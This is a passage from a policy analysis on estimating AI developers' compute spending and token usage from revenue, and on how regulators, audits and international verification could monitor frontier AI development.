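| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Two developers with the same research budget could therefore differ more than twofold in their spending on final runs. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works elsewhere. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's does not. Three companies are too few to show which share would apply to Anthropic.

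### What a large training run costs

An analyst can calculate the rental cost of a training run from its number of operations. The formula that Denain and Wu use is

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour.

The last column shows how many training runs of 10²⁶ operations could be bought with $1.7 billion, the size of a 10% error in Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The largest run Epoch knows of, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Epoch AI). For the main stage of training, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% and a price of $1.50–3.00 an hour for a chip with the H100's 16-bit speed.

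| Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of one run | Runs for $1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.50 | 80 million | $120 million | 14 |
| 25% | $2.00 | 112 million | $225 million | 8 |
| 15% | $3.00 | 187 million | $562 million | 3 |

At the middle estimate, the run would use about 52,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 4% of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Even a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.1 billion, less than the 10% error.

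The cost could also fall outside the table. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so a developer that trained at that precision with 25% utilisation and paid $1.45 an hour would spend about $80 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, would cost more per operation because generating answers uses chips less efficiently. A developer that had to rent chips at short notice in late 2026 might also pay more than these prices.

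A dollar of error in revenue can produce less than a dollar of error in estimated compute spending. If an analyst assumes that compute costs are 58% of revenue, a 10% error in revenue changes the compute estimate by about $1 billion, which is still enough to pay for four training runs at the middle cost estimate.

Because Anthropic has published its compute costs, an analyst would need revenue only to estimate how much of that spending went to serving customers. Suppose this took 15–25% of third-quarter revenue, where 15% is the figure for the first half of the year. Subtracting it from the total compute cost of $9.9 billion leaves $5.7–7.4 billion for research. If final training runs took 10–23% of that, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic spent $0.6–1.7 billion on them. At the highest and lowest costs in the table, this would pay for between 1 × 10²⁶ and 14 ×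 10²⁶ operations.

Those operations might have been used to train one large model or several smaller ones, and a model's training could have begun in an earlier quarter. The spending figures are therefore consistent with Anthropic completing either a run larger than Grok 4's during the quarter or no large run at all.

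## Uses in compute and usage monitoring

A monitor would not need estimates this rough if developers had to report how many tokens they process and how much compute they use. The main rules in Europe and the United States concern how much compute a developer used for training, which chips a company can obtain and how it manages risk. None of the rules in the table requires regular reports of inference volume.

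| Rule | What it measures | What companies have to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used in training, with extra duties above 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission and document training compute |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Operations used in training, above 10²⁶, and annual revenue, above $500 million | Publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Capacity of the chips available to certain foreign companies | Obtain a licence and check who customers are |
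| White House accord, September 2026 | No quantity | Set up internal controls and hire an auditor (voluntary) |

### What the existing rules cover

Under the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, the Commission can consider how many users a model below the threshold has when deciding whether to apply the extra duties to it. This is the closest the Act comes to measuring usage. The Act presumes that a model has a wide reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the number of customers is a poor guide to the number of tokens, since one company running agents all day can use more than thousands of occasional users.

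The three state laws use nearly identical thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can push a model over the threshold by continuing to train it. Operations used to answer customers' requests do not count. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

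Developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue have heavier duties, which in Illinois include a yearly independent audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The choice between gross and net accounting could therefore affect whether a developer has these duties. Suppose customers spend $300 million directly with a developer and another $300 million on its models through a cloud company. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it counts the cloud sales in full, but $360 million if it records only 20% of them. With the lower figure, it may avoid the heavier duties unless regulators apply their own definition of gross revenue.

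The US rule on remote access measures what chips could do, whether or not anyone uses them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will give companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

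Running constantly for a month, 760 H100s could process one to three trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model, assuming 10–30% utilisation. At 25% utilisation, they would take about 17 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A threshold of 760 H100s is therefore low enough to catch data centres far too small for frontier training, but a monitor could not use it to tell whether a data centre is busy or idle.

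*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, gives the government new information about who uses chips abroad. Since 2009, BIS had held that the controls did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers. It also exempts sales to US companies in five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore, from a separate licence requirement if the exporter reports them. These provisions could help a monitor count chips but not tokens.

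The White House accord is the least specific about quantities. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments for which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of the commitments concerns compute or usage, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the government announced no means of enforcing the accord.

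A bill before Congress could add physical data. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), it would require every AI data centre above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impacts each year, presumably including electricity use. Fifty megawatts is enough for roughly 45,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to power in Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI. But operators could keep confidential commercial information out of the public version of their reports, and electricity use alone would not separate inference from training.

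### How accurate an estimate has to be

Until companies report their usage, a monitor can try to estimate it from revenue. An estimate that is off by a factor of two may be accurate enough for some purposes but not for others.

Tracking the growth of the whole industry requires the least accuracy. If the industry's revenue triples in a year while its effective price falls by 40% to 80%, roughly the falls on Ramp and OpenRouter during 2026, the number of tokens grows 5-fold to 15-fold. This range is wide, but it excludes the 3-fold growth that revenue alone would suggest. Some errors also cancel across companies, since one developer's customers may be moving to cheaper models while another's move to more expensive ones, but this doesn't help with errors that affect every developer in the same direction, such as those from a general increase in caching.

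Checking a developer's own figures requires more accuracy, but large mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a developer reports 20 trillion API tokens and $300 million of API revenue in a month, an average of $15 per million tokens. At the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, the average can be that high only if at least half of the tokens are output. Output is a far smaller share of tokens on OpenRouter, so the token count is probably wrong or covers different sales than the revenue figure does.

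Smaller misstatements are harder to catch. If the upper limit of the analyst's estimate is twice the lower one, a developer whose true volume is at the upper limit could report half of it and still appear plausible. To be sure of catching a developer that leaves out more than a quarter of its tokens, the analyst needs an upper limit no more than a third above the lower one. In the earlier hypothetical example of a developer with $1 billion of monthly revenue, the estimate for paid use was this narrow only after the developer had disclosed its subscribers' usage and how it counted marketplace sales.

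A regulator could also use revenue to decide which firms to inspect. Suppose 10 of 100 companies that host AI models process enough tokens to concern it, and a revenue-based estimate flags 8 of those 10 along with 18 of the others. The regulator would inspect 26 companies instead of 100 and miss two of the 10. That may be a good trade if inspections are expensive, as long as being flagged carries no penalty, since most flagged companies are of no concern.

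This kind of screening adds little for today's largest developers, which regulators already know about and could inspect every year. It may become more useful as the number of developers grows. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ training operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, up from a handful now. But revenue is a poor way to find the companies that train these models, because a start-up may not have any revenue yet.

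Estimates based on revenue are not accurate enough to detect a particular training run. At the earlier middle estimate of $225 million, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. To detect it, a monitor would have to know the company's other compute spending to within about 2%.

A better estimate of sales would help detect undisclosed internal use only indirectly, by showing how much of the developer's capacity is left after serving customers. If customers use an estimated 40% of capacity, and that estimate could be off by a quarter in either direction, their actual use is between 30% and 50%, which leaves 50% to 70%. An internal project using 5% of capacity would be impossible to detect within that range, and even an exact figure for the remaining capacity would not show how much of it went to training.

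### How developers could respond

Estimates also become less reliable when developers know that a regulator uses them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Here, the relationship is between revenue and tokens, and developers control much of it.

Developers set their prices and decide which products to bundle. If a developer moves heavy users from metered billing to a flat monthly fee, it may earn less for the same number of tokens, which will lower an estimate based on revenue. Accounting standards also leave developers some discretion in how they record sales through partners. None of these choices requires a false statement, and each can have an ordinary business reason, so a monitor usually could not tell whether a developer made it to influence the estimate.

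Firms in other industries respond to thresholds. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, unusually many firms have reported having just under 50. An AI developer with revenue close to $500 million might have a similar incentive to stay below that figure, but the largest developers are so far above it that no plausible change in pricing or accounting would be enough.

The theorem of Chow and colleagues has a similar weakness because it assumes that firms maximise profit. A firm that changes its compute purchases to affect a regulator's estimate is no longer maximising profit, and the regulator would mistake the change for a difference in productivity or demand.

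Several things limit how far developers would go to lower the estimate. Looking small to regulators usually conflicts with a company's wish to impress investors with its size. Changing prices can drive away customers, and auditors expect a company to explain any change in its accounting. The incentive to manipulate the estimate is therefore weak if a statistics agency uses it only to track the industry, but much stronger if it determines who needs a licence. Inspecting some companies at random would help, because a company could not avoid those inspections by keeping its estimate low. A monitor would also have to keep comparing its estimates with real token counts, because the relationship between them may change once the estimate has consequences.

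### Financial information in proposals to verify AI agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and co-authors, lists "financial intelligence" among the methods a country could use to detect cheating without the other side's permission. This means monitoring large transactions related to AI development. Other such methods are satellite imagery, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use and customs records. Methods that do require permission include inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.

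The paper makes a modest claim for financial intelligence, treating it as a way to find unauthorised data centres or training, not to calculate how much output a company produces. This approach also looks at payments for chips and data-centre construction instead of revenue. These payments are better evidence of training because they happen before it begins.

The value of financial monitoring depends on who is paying. A purchase of 50,000 advanced chips would stand out if the buyer had no known AI business, but it would look routine if the buyer were Anthropic, which has very large spending commitments. Financial monitoring is therefore more promising for finding secret projects than for checking what known developers do with their capacity. But a government could pay for a project through its own agencies, leaving few transactions for another country to see.

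*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty in which the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, building on their intelligence agencies. A joint technical body would share everything it learned with both countries. Following arms control treaties, the draft has each side promise not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", which it defines as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. This definition does not include financial records, although intelligence agencies could presumably collect them too.

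Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for using outside information as a reason to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency had no way to get inspectors into the sites. An unusual pattern in an AI company's finances could similarly justify a request to inspect, but it would not secure access.

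In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put more weight on access. They argue that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. They add that the same approaches could apply to domestic regulation of companies. A national regulator can use them much more easily than a foreign government because it can order a company to open its records.

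### The case for reporting tokens directly

The simplest use of that power would be to require developers to publish their token counts. Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to treat AI developers like oil and gas producers, with standard definitions and regular figures for volume, revenue per unit and cost per unit. They also want to know how much of a developer's contracted computing capacity suppliers have delivered and how much is in use. They argue mainly that investors cannot otherwise judge whether Anthropic's spending on capacity will pay off. They think disclosure is especially important because the company's seven founders will hold 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters, leaving outside shareholders with little influence.

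The same figures would help a monitor. Token counts would replace the least reliable step in estimating usage, and figures for capacity in use would help distinguish a busy developer from one waiting for customers. Strauss and O'Reilly also expect Anthropic's filing to set a precedent for other developers that go public. They say that existing SEC rules can largely address the missing details of Anthropic's relationships with its cloud suppliers, but that token reporting would need new industry standards.

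An earlier proposal, *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025), called for the disclosure of the number of API calls, the number of monthly API users, and the distribution of usage across models and countries. It argued that companies should disclose the measures their own managers use to allocate resources, as they already do when they report results for separate business lines. A monitor could use call counts to calculate the rate of misuse per request, which is not possible with token counts alone.

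Developers could reasonably object that some of this is commercially sensitive. A competitor that knows a developer's revenue and token volume can calculate its average price. That average combines the effects of discounts, caching and model choice, so it would not expose any single customer's contract. Cost per token is more sensitive, because together with the average price it gives the profit margin, which a large customer could use to negotiate a lower price. Google already publishes its token volumes, though not the matching revenue, which suggests that volume alone is not too sensitive to release.

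A regulator could instead collect the figures in confidence and publish only industry totals. But totals offer little protection when there are few firms. If only two developers reported, each could subtract its own tokens from the total to find the other's. Delaying publication by a year would make the figures less useful to competitors, but also to monitors, because effective prices can fall by more than half in that time. Confidential reports would not help investors either.

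Reporting should cost little for tokens that customers pay for individually, because developers already count them for billing. Free and internal use may require new records. When a cloud company runs a developer's models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's on Azure, the cloud company may hold the count. Auditing would probably cost more than counting. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers, but those audits cover safety practices rather than usage records. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would spare small companies the expense.

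Agreeing on a common token is difficult, but oil and gas producers have managed with an imperfect unit. They conventionally count 6,000 cubic feet of gas as one barrel of oil because the two contain about the same energy, though they often sell for very different prices. Regulators could choose a similar convention for tokens, provided that nobody treated it as a measure of value or compute.

Reported volumes also need an auditor because companies may have reasons to inflate them. The *Wishlist* cites the dispute over whether Twitter's user numbers included fake accounts. A developer whose share price depended on token growth might be tempted to count its own test traffic or make its models write longer answers. Reporting paid, free and internal tokens separately would make the test traffic easier to spot, and a count of requests would help detect the longer answers.

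### Estimating usage between audits

Direct reporting and revenue-based estimates can work together. If developers published an audited token count once a year, a monitor could use it as an anchor and estimate the quarters in between from revenue. The calculation is

tokens now = tokens at the audit × growth in revenue ÷ change in effective price,

where the last two terms are the current figures divided by those at the audit. The revenue has to come from the same sales as the token count.

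Suppose an audit finds that a developer sold 1,000 trillion API tokens in a quarter for $2 billion, an effective price of $2 per million tokens. The developer then publishes its API revenue each quarter but not its token counts. The monitor thinks the effective price is falling by 5% to 25% a quarter. A 25% fall would be slightly faster than the fall on Ramp in 2026.

| Quarters since the audit | API revenue | Tokens if the price falls 5% a quarter | Tokens if it falls 25% a quarter | Upper estimate ÷ lower |
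|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.4 billion | 1,263 trillion | 1,600 trillion | 1.3 |
| 2 | $3.0 billion | 1,662 trillion | 2,667 trillion | 1.6 |
| 3 | $3.6 billion | 2,099 trillion | 4,267 trillion | 2.0 |
| 4 | $4.2 billion | 2,578 trillion | 6,637 trillion | 2.6 |

Three months after the audit, the estimate is accurate enough to catch a developer that leaves out more than 25% of its tokens. After a year, it is useful only for the general trend. How often to audit therefore depends on what the estimate is used for. The estimate's range would widen faster for a developer whose prices fell as quickly as OpenRouter's, which dropped by about 40% a quarter on average between January and November 2026.

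The next audit also improves the earlier estimates. Suppose the auditors find that the developer sold 3,500 trillion tokens in the fourth quarter, so the effective price has fallen to $1.20. If the price fell by between 5% and 25% that quarter, it must have been between $1.26 and $1.60 in the third. The developer therefore sold between 2,250 trillion and 2,850 trillion tokens in the third quarter, a much narrower range than the monitor had at the time. A developer that misreported its usage between audits would have to expect this comparison.

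A few more audited figures would keep the estimates usable for longer. The shares of cached input and of output tokens would let the monitor separate changes in the mix of tokens from changes in price, and a count of subscribers' tokens would cover usage that is hard to infer from revenue.

The developers' customers could supply some of the missing information on prices. Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI Token Costs and MD&A Disclosure* advises that US public companies may have to disclose what they spend on tokens if the amount is material, or large enough to matter to investors. It also advises companies whose managers track token consumption to consider whether they have to report it. A customer that published both its spending and its token consumption would reveal its effective price, including discounts. Even a dozen such customers would be unrepresentative, since companies with large AI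 bills get the best prices, but quarterly changes in the prices they paid could help a monitor judge whether prices had fallen by 5% or 25%.
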